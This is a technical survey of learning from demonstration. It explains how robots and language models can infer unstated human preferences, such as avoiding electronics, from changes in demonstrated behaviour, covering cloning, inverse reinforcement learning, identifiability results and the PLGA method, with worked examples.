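# Inferring Hidden Human Preferences from Changes in Demonstrated Behaviour, and the Limits of Language Models for the Task

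## Demonstrations, hidden preferences and state abstractions

In learning from demonstration, a person teaches a robot a task by doing it or by steering the robot through it, and software turns the recording into behaviour for new situations. This lets people who could never write a controller teach a robot. However, the recording shows what the person did and usually not why. Since 2024, researchers have tried to fill this gap with language models, which hold a good deal of common knowledge about what people care about because they learn from large collections of text. The researchers tell the model that a person acted differently in two situations and ask what unstated preference could explain the difference.

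Suppose a person's task is to "throw away the can". The person walks straight over a shirt lying between the can and the bin, but in another room goes around a drill lying in the same place, without ever mentioning electronics. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) recorded demonstrations of this kind for *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* by steering Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, over a shirt and around a drill. They then tested the robot on two new floors, one with a pair of trousers to walk across and one with a laptop to avoid.

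The wish to keep clear of electronics is a hidden preference, something the person cares about in the task but the instruction does not state. A robot that copies the two walks has the instruction, the camera images and the movements. One image shows a drill and the other a shirt, but the images may also differ in the light, the colour of the floor or the position of the bin. The robot cannot tell from the recording which difference the person was responding to. When a laptop appears, it has no basis for treating the laptop like the drill rather than like the shirt.

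### Copying the actions

At each moment the robot is in a state s, which covers what it observes of the scene and of itself, and takes an action a. A trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) is the sequence of states and actions that makes up one demonstration or one robot run. A policy π is a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to get a policy from demonstrations, treats the problem as prediction: given the state, predict the person's action. In goal-conditioned behavioural cloning the policy also receives the instruction, written ℓ, and training minimises the loss

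L = E[ ‖π(s, ℓ) − a‖² ]

For every recorded moment, the training program computes the squared distance between the action the policy predicts and the action the person took. E stands for the average over all recorded moments. Training adjusts the policy until this average is small.

The loss depends only on the actions, so if the floor was grey whenever there was a drill, a policy that detours on grey floors has the same loss as one that detours around drills. The link between grey floors and detours is a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the demonstrations by accident and fails in new scenes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes a classic case from driving. The camera images include a dashboard indicator that lights up when the driver brakes, and the cloned policy learns to brake when the indicator is already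 on. Hiding the dashboard would help here, which fits the counter-intuitive finding of de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, that access to more information can make a cloned policy worse. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, note that such policies predict the recorded actions well, and so have a low training loss, but perform poorly once they control the system.

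Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, state the condition formally. An observation contains factors u that cause the right action and other factors v that do not. If u and v are statistically dependent in the training data, so that p(u, v) ≠ p(u)p(v), then v also predicts the action, and the policy may come to rely on it. They demonstrated this with π₀, a vision-language-action model (a large network that maps images and an instruction directly to robot movements). They fine-tuned it on two sets of recordings, each with its own camera position, object and instruction. When they combined one set's camera position with the other's instruction, the robot tended to do the task that belonged to the camera position, and its success rate was 0.2. Adding recordings of a third object from both positions removed the shortcut and raised the success rate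 to 0.75.

Newer models still have this problem. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, similarly swapped tasks and viewpoints in simulation. A model trained by cloning alone never completed the instructed task and often did the one it associated with the viewpoint. Also training the model to predict future states, represented without viewpoint or background, raised the success rate to 0.58.

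A bookshelf task in *CUPID* (2025) is closer to the can and the drill, because the demonstrations contain two behaviours and a real reason for choosing between them. The robot pulls a book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top of it. In the training set, each motion occurred more often with one background colour. The researchers traced failures to demonstrations that paired the horizontal pull with a white background, rebalanced the data, and reached 84% success.

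All of these repairs rely on what the engineers already knew. Camera position and background colour are irrelevant to the task whoever gives the instruction, so engineers can vary them, filter them out or train the policy to ignore them. But a drill on the floor matters to one person and not to another.

### Estimating a reward

Another approach is to infer what the person was trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by estimating a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives states or trajectories a numerical score that represents what the person wants, and a robot can use it to search for the trajectory with the highest score. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal under the unknown reward.

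Real people are not optimal, so most later work assumes that they only tend towards better trajectories. The standard form of this assumption comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2008 paper on driving routes, where the recorded behaviour was noisy and imperfect. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

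P(τ | θ) = exp(R(τ; θ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′; θ))

R(τ; θ) is the total reward of the trajectory for a person with preference θ, and the sum runs over every trajectory τ′ that the person could have taken. As an invented example, suppose there are only two paths, a detour whose extra walking reduces the reward by 1 and a path across the drill that reduces it by w. The probability of the detour is then 1 / (1 + exp(1 − w)). A person who does not mind drills (w = 0) still takes the detour 27% of the time, and a person with w = 4 takes it 95% of the time. Estimation looks for the values of θ, here w, that make the recorded trajectories most probable.

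A reward has an advantage over a copied action, because a penalty on going near electronics would also apply to the laptop. But the reward must contain a term that covers both drills and laptops, and somebody or something has to supply that term. Many different rewards also fit the same walk. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, studied a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. One curved path can be consistent with a preference for staying close to the person, avoiding the laptop, or both. With few demonstrations, reward models learn spurious correlations, much as cloned policies do. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that demonstrations show how to do a task but not what matters for it.

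### Language-guided abstraction

Both approaches would work better if the robot started from the right features, that is, from the describable or computable properties of the scene that bear on the task. A state abstraction is a reduced description of the scene that keeps only those. Engineers have usually built such descriptions by hand for each task. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, gave the job to a language model. Their method, language-guided abstraction or LGA, has three steps:

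1. A captioning program turns the camera image into a list of features in words, such as the objects present and their colours.
2. A language model receives the list and the instruction, and selects the features that matter for the task.
3. The program converts the selected features back into an image that shows only them.

The abstract state is ŝ = f(s, ℓ) = C⁻¹(LM(C(s), ℓ)), where C is the captioner, C⁻¹ its inverse and LM the query to the language model. Training uses the same squared error as before, with π(ŝ) in place of π(s, ℓ). The instruction is used only to choose the features, and the policy never receives it. This helps with new wording. A robot that has learned from "bring me a tomato" and "bring me an apple" can act on "bring me a fruit", since the language model can identify which objects are fruits.

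The LGA experiments used a simulated tabletop with 29 object types and 81 colours and textures. GPT-4, a current model at the time, received the instruction and one object type or colour at a time, and answered yes or no to whether it was relevant. These answers were used to make a mask over the image, with ones at the pixels of relevant objects and zeros elsewhere. Across 13 scenarios and with 10 to 50 demonstrations, policies that used these masks succeeded more often than cloned policies given the same number of demonstrations. Eighteen participants took significantly longer to select features by hand than to correct the model's list. In a test for spurious correlations, policies were trained on objects in some colours and then tested on new colours or with an added distractor, and those that used masks again did better than the cloned ones.

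Conditions in the simulator were favourable because it supplied perfect outlines and labels for every object, and three of the authors decided what counted as relevant in the test scenes. On a real Spot robot, a captioner had to name the objects, and wrong captions caused most of the failures.

LGA fails on the can-and-drill example even when the captions are perfect. In one room the list is can, bin, shirt, and in the other it is can, bin, drill. The language model is asked which features matter for "throw away the can", and the sensible answer in both rooms is the can and the bin. LGA then sets the drill's pixels to zero along with the shirt's. It can keep an obstacle in view when the instruction names it, as in the simulated task "sweep the block without touching the pan", but "throw away the can" names no obstacle.

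If the can and the bin stand in the same places in both rooms, the two abstract states are identical but the recorded actions differ. With equally many demonstrations of each kind, the policy minimizes its squared training error by predicting the average of the two actions, which steers the robot halfway between the straight line and the detour. More demonstrations of the same two walks would not change this, because the policy no longer has any input that distinguishes the rooms.

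Giving the policy the original image alongside the abstract one, which Peng and colleagues also tested in the LGA experiments, can soften the loss. This makes the drill visible again, along with everything else that happened to differ between the recordings. Hwang and colleagues tried something similar for rewards. Setting the features that a language model judged irrelevant to zero worked poorly, because any mistake by the model permanently removed useful information. Keeping those features but penalising the reward function for reacting to them was more robust to mistakes. Neither change gives the robot a reason to treat the drill as important.

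### Instruction-based filtering since 2024

Current systems still use the instruction to select objects, mostly to help vision-language-action models cope with clutter. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), a vision-language model lists the objects that the instruction involves, and the system suppresses the background and all other objects. In *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) paint distracting objects out of the image, on the premise that an instruction "already specifies which objects matter". When the task was to put a spoon on a towel among 18 similar-looking objects, this raised the success rate from 43.0% to 77.5%. In a second task with a carrot and a plate, the same filtering did worse than leaving the clutter in.

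The premise is reasonable for picking up the right spoon but false for the walk to the bin. The policy cannot avoid the drill if a filter has removed it from the image.

In *LENS* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026), the model takes into account which objects block a movement as well as the words of the instruction. The prompt for the motion planner also forbids it to leave out objects between the robot and the goal. That rule concerns only geometry, so it would keep both the drill and the shirt in the scene description whatever the person prefers. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) deletes nothing. It uses masks to point the visual encoder to the selected objects and leaves every pixel available to the policy, but something still has to decide which objects to select.

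### The missing variable

In formal terms, LGA picks the most probable abstraction given the scene and the instruction, so two people who give the same instruction in the same room get the same one. Peng and colleagues, in the paper with the drill, add the hidden preference θ as a third input:

ŝ = f(s, ℓ, θ)

For a cautious person, θ is "avoid electronics". The abstraction then keeps the can, the bin and the drill in one room, and only the can and the bin in the other. It also keeps the laptop when the robot later encounters one. Someone who minds stepping on clean laundry more than stepping over tools has a different θ, and the right abstraction for that person keeps the shirt.

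Because the robot does not know θ, the probability of an abstraction is an average over the possible preferences:

P(ŝ | s, ℓ) = Σ P(ŝ | s, ℓ, θ) · P(θ | s, ℓ)

The sum runs over all values of θ. The first factor is what LGA already asks a language model for, with the preference added to the prompt. The second is the probability of each preference before anyone observes the person's behaviour. This is hard to estimate from the scene and the instruction alone, because the person may or may not care about each additional object on the floor. The demonstrations provide the missing evidence, and Peng and colleagues use it in preference-conditioned language-guided abstraction (PLGA), which asks a language model to explain why the person's behaviour changed between two scenes.

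## What a change in behaviour can and cannot show about a preference

What the walks over the shirt and around the drill can show depends on what stayed the same between them. Peng and colleagues write in the abstract of the PLGA paper that changes in behaviour reveal "differences in preferences". Their algorithm instead assumes that a single θ underlies both walks and that only the scene changed.

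The algorithm assumes that the person and their preferences stay the same. Someone who always avoids electronics walks straight through one room and makes a detour in the other because only the second contains electronics. Under the abstract's wording, the walks could also come from two people who want different things, or from one person who wanted something else the day before. Such walks could differ even in the same room, and there would be no single θ for a robot to infer.

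Whether a preference counts as fixed depends partly on how it is described. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, gives the example of eating when hungry, which can be called a wish to eat that comes and goes or a constant preference for eating when hungry. Similarly, a person may avoid drills only while a child is in the house. This is one fixed preference if the scene description mentions the child, but without that detail the person seems to change their mind for no reason.

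PLGA records a change in behaviour as a yes-or-no variable, the behaviour-change signal Δ, which is 1 when two demonstrations differ in a way the instruction does not explain. A Δ of 0 does not rule out a hidden preference, although Peng and colleagues assume it does. Someone who dislikes stepping over anything will detour around both the shirt and the drill, so Δ is 0 even though the preference is strong. To detect it, the robot would also need a demonstration in a room with an empty floor.

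### Two walks and four candidate preferences

How much the two walks show can be worked out for an invented case. Suppose the short route costs 4 and the detour costs 6, and passing an object the person dislikes costs 5 more. The reward of a route is minus its cost, and the person chooses by the exponential model described earlier. Someone who does not mind the object takes the short route with probability

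e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.88

and the detour with probability 0.12. For someone who dislikes the object, the short route costs 9, so the probabilities become 0.05 and 0.95.

The robot starts with four candidate preferences, each with a prior probability of 1/4. It then observes the short route past the shirt and the detour around the drill. To get each candidate's posterior probability, it multiplies the probabilities of the two walks under that candidate and divides by the sum of these products for all four.

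| Candidate preference | Probability of the two walks | Posterior | Posterior after a detour around a laptop | Posterior after a short route past a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length matters | 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.105 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Avoid electronics | 0.88 × 0.95 ≈ 0.839 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Avoid sharp tools | 0.88 × 0.95 ≈ 0.839 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Avoid anything on the floor | 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 | 0.02 | 0.05 | below 0.01 |

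The two walks nearly eliminate two of the candidates and leave the other two equally probable, because a drill is both electronic and sharp. More recordings of the same walks would not separate them. If the person repeats both walks, "only length matters" falls below 0.01, but "avoid electronics" and "avoid sharp tools" stay at just under one half each. With these two scenes, only the prior can favour one over the other. If the robot's prior made aversion to electronics three times as likely as aversion to sharp tools, that ratio would be the same after the walks.

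A third scene with a laptop can distinguish "avoid electronics" from "avoid sharp tools", because a laptop is electronic but not sharp. A detour raises the probability of "avoid electronics" to 0.84, and a straight walk raises that of "avoid sharp tools" to 0.85. A kitchen knife would work equally well, but a detour would then favour "avoid sharp tools" and a straight walk "avoid electronics".

Besides Δ, the calculation uses which walk was the detour, and PLGA discards this information. Peng and colleagues list as a limitation that their method uses only the fact that behaviour changed, not how it changed. The loss is considerable, as we can see by adding a fifth candidate, "avoid clothing". A person with this preference would probably go around the shirt and straight past the drill, so the actual walks favour "avoid electronics" over "avoid clothing" by about 150 to 1. Given only that the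 walks differed, the two candidates are equally probable.

The calculation also assumes that the same person took both walks. If one person walked past the shirt and another went around the drill, the first walk is no evidence about the second person, and the contrast between the scenes, which was the reason for collecting a pair, is lost. For the second person, "avoid electronics", "avoid sharp tools" and "avoid anything on the floor" each have a probability of 0.32, and "only length matters" has a probability of 0.04.

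### Why one environment leaves many rewards possible

The robot had only four candidates to consider. If it has to choose among all possible reward functions, even unlimited observation of behaviour in one environment is not enough to identify the right one. An environment here means everything except the reward, namely the possible states, the available actions and the rules by which actions lead from one state to another.

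Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Some rewards are different ways of writing down the same wishes. Adding a constant to the reward of every state, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, leaves every choice as it was, just as it makes no difference whether one counts in dollars or cents. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as harmless. (They also set aside the reward that is the same everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal.)

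Other rewards represent different wishes that happen to produce the same behaviour in the current environment. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability and illustrate it with a grid of squares and walls, in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may do so because only x has a reward, or another square y may also have a smaller one, with the agent passing through y whenever this does not lengthen the path. The observer can find out which is true by moving the walls. In one new layout, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which also shows roughly how much more x is worth.

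Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the full set of rewards that fit one policy, for an agent that follows a version of the exponential choice model. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) the probability that this leads to state s′. The number γ, below 1, is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards, and λ measures how random the choices are. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

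r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the observed policy. The sum runs over all next states s′. Since v is arbitrary, there are infinitely many such rewards, with one free number for each state.

This is because a choice depends on both the immediate reward of an action and the value of where it leads, and the observer sees only the combined effect. In the drill room, the person may dislike passing the drill, giving it a reward of −5. Or they may not mind the drill but gain 5 from walking along the far side of the room, perhaps because of the view. The detour then has a total reward of −1 and the short route −4. The difference is still 3, so the person makes the detour 95% of the time in either case.

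In the shirt room example, a person who likes the far side of the room for its own sake would also use it when a shirt is on the floor, provided the rooms are otherwise alike. A change in behaviour therefore rules out explanations that apply equally to both scenes, but leaves every explanation that involves some difference between them.

### What several environments can settle

Amin and Singh showed that an observer who can design the environments can remove all experimental ambiguity. Their procedure first finds the agent's best and worst states by pairing states and letting the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice reveals which of the two it prefers. One experiment can compare many pairs at once and halve the number of contenders. Then, for every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the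 worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The observer adjusts α until the agent is close to indifferent, which places the state on a scale between worst and best.

With d states and a permitted error of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), so doubling the number of states adds a constant number of experiments. The observer must be able to build any environment, including ones where an action moves the agent across the map at random, and the agent must behave optimally in each.

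Amin and Singh accept that such freedom is unrealistic and also studied an observer who can only place walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With the best single maze they tried, the estimated reward of at least one square was still off by more than 5. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible strategy.

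The result of Cao and colleagues requires far fewer environments. If the observer knows the agent's policy in two environments with the same reward that differ suitably in their discount factors or in where actions lead, the observer can determine the reward up to an added constant. The observer can also determine the scale, because the agent is not perfectly optimal. It makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose a little, so the frequency of its mistakes shows how large the differences in reward are. This works only if the observer knows λ. The observer must also know the probability of every action in every state, which in principle requires endless observation. If the two environments differ too little, small errors in these probabilities cause large errors in the inferred reward.

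*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward up to a constant. Each environment has one unknown value per state, so two environments with |S| states have 2|S| unknowns. Comparing the two policies gives one linear equation for each state and action. The reward is fixed up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. This condition is equivalent to that of Cao and colleagues but, unlike theirs, is easy to check on a computer.

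Quite small differences between environments can be enough to recover the reward. Rolland and colleagues recovered it in a grid of 100 squares from two environments that differed only in the probability that a move ended in a random neighbouring square, which was 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other.

But in some environments, no number of observed agents is enough to identify the reward. This happens when the state includes an exogenous variable, one that develops regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. In a grid with wind, the reward remained ambiguous however many agents Rolland and colleagues observed, but the reward they recovered from four agents in different winds was good enough to train an optimal policy for a new wind. The object on the floor is also an exogenous variable if the person never moves it. No number of walks can show whether the person would rather be in rooms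 with drills or in rooms with shirts, but the robot can choose a route through either without this information.

Restricting the possible rewards also helps. In a model of a firm's investments, with 400 states and an exogenous variable, the equations had rank 552, but identifying the reward required 799. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, capital and investment), the policies determined it exactly. A list of candidate preferences helps a robot in a similar way, as long as the right one is on the list.

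Two recorded walks do not meet the conditions of these theorems. Cao, Rolland and their colleagues assume the observer knows the whole policy, but a walk shows only one action for each state the person passed through. Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments, but the robot gets only the rooms the person happened to demonstrate in. All three papers assume the agent pursues one fixed reward and plans either perfectly or with a known kind of noise. Rolland and colleagues concede that people do not fit this model. They extend their results to a wider class of noise but leave open whether it describes real behaviour any better.

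The theorems also differ from this example in a way that more data would not fix. They keep the states the same and change the consequences of actions, whereas between the shirt room and the drill room the object changes and walking works as before. Even a perfect estimate would give the robot one number for passing the shirt and one for passing the drill, but none for the laptop, which appears in neither room. The identifiability results take the features as given, so they cannot be used to find the feature that links the drill to the laptop.

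### Other explanations of the same change

The detour also has possible explanations other than a preference, and a robot that ignores them will infer preferences that don't exist.

The simplest explanation for a change in behaviour is noise. In the worked example, a person who cares only about length still makes a pointless detour 12% of the time. Two walks by this person differ with probability 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or 21%. A robot that searches a large set of demonstrations for pairs that differ will therefore find many that differ only by chance. Noise is also the easiest explanation to test, because a random detour is unlikely to recur when the person walks through the same room again.

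A false belief can lead a person to make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose someone takes a detour around a drill because they believe it is plugged in and might start, when it actually has no battery. They want to avoid injury and have no objection to electronics. A robot that learned "avoid electronics" from this behaviour would keep making the detour after the person had found out that the drill was harmless. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) counts false beliefs among the systematic departures from rationality that the usual noise models do not cover.

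The straight walk may also mislead, because the person might have gone around the shirt if they had noticed it. If they did not notice it, their route is no evidence that they are happy to step on clothes. If the robot leaves this walk out of the calculation, the probability of "avoid anything on the floor" rises from 0.02 to 0.32, level with the two leading candidates. To test this, someone would have to point out the shirt and watch what the person does next.

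Physical constraints are a particular problem when the person demonstrates by steering a robot. The operator might steer a legged robot over a shirt but around a drill only because the drill is hard and bulky and the robot may stumble over it. In the experiment with Spot, Peng and colleagues stipulated that the user wanted to avoid electronics, so the true preference was known. But the laptop used in the test was both electronic and hard, like the drill, and the trousers were neither, like the shirt, so a robot that had learned to walk only on soft things would also have passed. Testing with a cardboard box, which is hard but not electronic, would have distinguished the two rules.

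Lastly, the person may be following a habit. They may go around that part of the second room because a table stood there until last week, in which case they would keep taking the detour after someone removed the drill. Removing the drill and changing nothing else is the most informative test for several of these cases, because it shows whether the drill matters at all. It does not show why the drill matters, since a person with a false belief about it and a person who dislikes electronics would both go straight once it was gone.

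### Preferences and planning errors

A person's behaviour depends on what they want and on how they turn it into action, including through habits and false beliefs, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call what the person wants the reward, R, and how they turn it into action the planner, p. Together these give the policy, π = p(R), which describes what the person would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer who knows all of π can work out p and R.

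Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour cannot identify a person's preferences, because for any policy and any reward there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward. A person who goes around drills and laptops may dislike electronics and plan well, love electronics and plan so badly that they always pick the route they like least, or want nothing and follow a fixed rule. All three take the same route in every room, so the laptop scene cannot tell them apart. It separated the candidates in the worked example because that example assumed a planner, the exponential model.

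The usual remedy in science is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, and Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this fails too. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. From any policy one can build three odd explanations with very little extra code:

- a planner that ignores the reward and carries out the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
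- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward just described multiplied by −1

These are among the shortest possible explanations, since any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation, one that matches how people judge each other's rationality, is much longer. It has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image of almost the same length, with the planner and reward reversed.

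The last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. Human biases are complicated, but so is human behaviour, so the complexity of the biases does not show that a shorter explanation of the behaviour exists. If the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour combines their real wishes with their real way of planning, then the odd explanations, which are built from the policy, would be slightly longer than the true one. One could also object that the same argument applies to physics, where the laws could simply list every event in the history of the universe, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless there. Neither objection rules out the mirror image, which is so close in length to the original that simplicity gives hardly any reason to choose between a reward and its exact opposite.

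People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions which they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as a mistake. In one of their examples, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She might want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she might want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. An observer could learn more about which she wants by watching her when she knows Bob's hand, but only by assuming that she acts sensibly on that knowledge.

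Armstrong later wrote that the result is neither irrelevant nor a case for radical scepticism. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for a learning system to make sense of everything people have written about them, from psychology papers to fiction. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled, and the system cannot interpret the writing unless it already has the distinctions it is supposed to learn from it. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences, and such differences could help to locate the biases.

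The mirror-image explanation, that the person loves drills and is bad at approaching them, is a remote worry for a household robot. Nobody would seriously propose it, and a language model trained on human writing is unlikely to either. But the robot still needs an assumption about how people plan, which it can't get from behaviour alone, and language models tend to assume that people are more rational than they are. The argument matters more in practice for habits. If a person takes a detour out of habit, whether a robot should copy it depends on whether the habit is part of what the person wants or an error they would like to be rid of, and recordings of their walks can't settle that, however many there are.

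### What people attend to when they plan

Psychology experiments on how people plan can supply some of what behaviour alone leaves open. PLGA depends on one finding from such experiments. Peng and colleagues assume that a person's behaviour reveals which things that person includes in their mental picture of the task. They cite Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), who tested in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* whether people leave out of this picture whatever does not affect their plan.

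The theory behind the experiments gives each simplified picture c a value:

value of c = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the plan a person would make if only the things in c existed, U(π_c) is how well this plan works in the real environment, and |c| is the number of things in c. Including an obstacle takes one unit of effort, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the plan by more than one unit.

In the first experiment, 161 participants steered a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles in full view. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. As the theory predicted, they reported more awareness of obstacles that a good simplified picture would include than of those it would leave out. The result was the same when the obstacles disappeared before the first move, which forced participants to plan the whole route in advance.

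People might remember an obstacle just because it was near their path, so Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were important for choosing the route but far from the best path. Participants then said which of two places had contained an obstacle, and the theory predicted their accuracy and confidence. Two control groups saw the same mazes without having to plan. One looked at them as patterns during an unrelated task, and the other followed a trail of markers along a route an earlier participant had taken. Even after the researchers accounted for what the control groups remembered, the theory helped explain what the planners remembered. In another version, participants had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to reveal them, and they tended to look at the ones the theory predicted.

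This is good evidence that people attend to the things that matter for their plans. It supports PLGA's step from behaviour to attention, but Ho and colleagues set the participants' goal themselves and predicted attention from it, whereas PLGA has to infer an unknown preference from a route. Everyone in the mazes was also trying to reach the same kind of goal in few steps, so the experiments did not involve the kind of personal preferences that θ represents.

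The theory also implies that a weak preference can fail to show in behaviour. Suppose the penalty for stepping on the shirt is 2.5 instead of 5. The short route then has a total penalty of 6.5 and the detour 6, so going around the shirt would be slightly better. But the gain of 0.5 is less than the one unit of effort it takes to consider the shirt, so the person leaves it out of the plan and walks over it, and the recording looks exactly as it would if they didn't mind at all.

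Ho and colleagues did not explain how people find a good simplification without first considering every object. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose that people build the simplification as they plan. They imagine the next part of the route, look where it leads, and add an object only when this search shows it is relevant to what comes next. A model that works this way makes useful predictions while representing only a small subset of the objects.

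The two walks therefore do not give the robot equally strong evidence. If noise, habit and physical constraints are unlikely, a detour around the drill shows that the person considered the drill when planning and found avoiding it worth two extra units of walking. The walk over the shirt may mean that the person does not mind, that they mind too little to think about it, or that they never noticed the shirt.

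## How a language model proposes candidate preferences from two scenes

PLGA first uses a program to compare recordings and detect whether the person's behaviour changed. A language model, GPT-4 in the 2024 experiments, then suggests preferences that could explain the change.

### Detecting a change in behaviour

The program draws pairs of demonstrations at random from the recordings for one instruction ℓ. Each pair has two starting scenes, s and s′, and two trajectories, τ and τ′. The program sets Δ to 1 if

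‖τ − τ′‖ > κ and f(s, ℓ) = f(s′, ℓ)

and to 0 otherwise. The first condition says that the Euclidean distance between the trajectories exceeds a threshold κ. The second says that LGA, which knows only the scene and the instruction, produces the same abstraction for both scenes. In the PLGA paper, Peng and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.2 worked well for their simulated tabletop tasks. (Their pseudocode squares the distance before comparing it with κ, which would amount to a threshold of about 0.45.)

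The second condition is necessary because people move differently for many ordinary reasons. If the bin is in the left corner of one room and the right corner of the other, the walks differ, but the instruction accounts for the difference. LGA's abstraction is a mask that shows where the can and the bin are, so the masks differ too and Δ stays at 0. If the can and the bin are in the same places in both rooms, the masks are identical, so a large difference between the walks must come from something the masks leave out.

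The test can give false alarms. Suppose each recording consists of ten waypoints measured in metres, and a person walks past the same shirt twice, the second time 7 cm further to the left throughout. The distance between the trajectories is √(10 × 0.07²) ≈ 0.22, so Δ is 1 although nothing of interest changed. With forty waypoints, a shift of 3.5 cm would give the same result. A pause at the start of the second walk has a similar effect, because the program then compares each later waypoint with one further along the path and counts two identical routes as different.

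The simulated demonstrations largely avoided these problems because a program, rather than a person, performed them, and each action consisted of only two poses, such as where to pick up an object and where to put it down.

An error in LGA can also cause a false alarm. If the instruction is "sweep the block without touching the pan" and the language model wrongly leaves out the pan, the masks match. A detour around the pan then counts as unexplained, even though it follows from the instruction.

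Misses are just as easy to construct. If the bin in the drill room stands ten centimetres further to the left, the masks differ and Δ is 0, whatever the person did about the drill. Two recordings from a real home will almost never produce identical masks. Many pairs matched in the simulator because target objects appeared in one of three fixed positions. Comparing lists of relevant objects instead of masks would make the test usable in more rooms, but a bin in a different corner would then cause a false alarm.

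A second task in the Spot demonstration shows another way to miss a hidden preference. The person wanted the can to go in a recycling bin if there was one and otherwise in the trash. Given "throw away the can", LGA would sensibly keep both bins in a room that has both. The abstraction for that room would then differ from the one for a room with only a trash can, so the formula would give Δ = 0 and miss the preference. This does less harm than missing the drill, because the recycling bin stays visible to the policy, which may learn from the demonstrations to use it.

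The test also depends on what is recorded. If the recording stores only the route, the test can't detect a change when a person slows down beside the drill but follows the same path.

### The preference query

When Δ is 1, a program compares the captions of the two scenes and fills in a prompt with the following content:

1. There are two scenes, and the user takes a different trajectory in one than in the other.
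2. The scenes have certain features in common, which the prompt lists.
3. Certain other features appear only in the first scene or only in the second, again with a list for each.
4. The model should name the most likely high-level preferences behind the difference, each in a few words with one reason and a confidence score. The scores must add up to 1.

The two walks share two features, the can and the bin. The shirt appears only in the first scene and the drill only in the second. The table shows what a reply might look like, with invented candidates and scores. The last column is not part of the reply, and the model could not fill it in from the prompt.

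| Candidate preference | Reason | Score | Fits the actual walks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid electronics | A drill is easy to damage | 0.35 | Yes |
| Avoid stepping on clothing | The shirt would get dirty | 0.25 | No |
| Avoid sharp tools | A drill bit can cause injury | 0.20 | Yes |
| Avoid hard obstacles | It is easy to trip over a drill | 0.10 | Yes |
| Pick up tools on the way | The drill needs putting away | 0.10 | No |

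PLGA keeps the candidate with the highest score, here "avoid electronics", and passes it to the query that builds the new abstraction. If no candidate scores clearly higher than the others, PLGA can ask the person instead.

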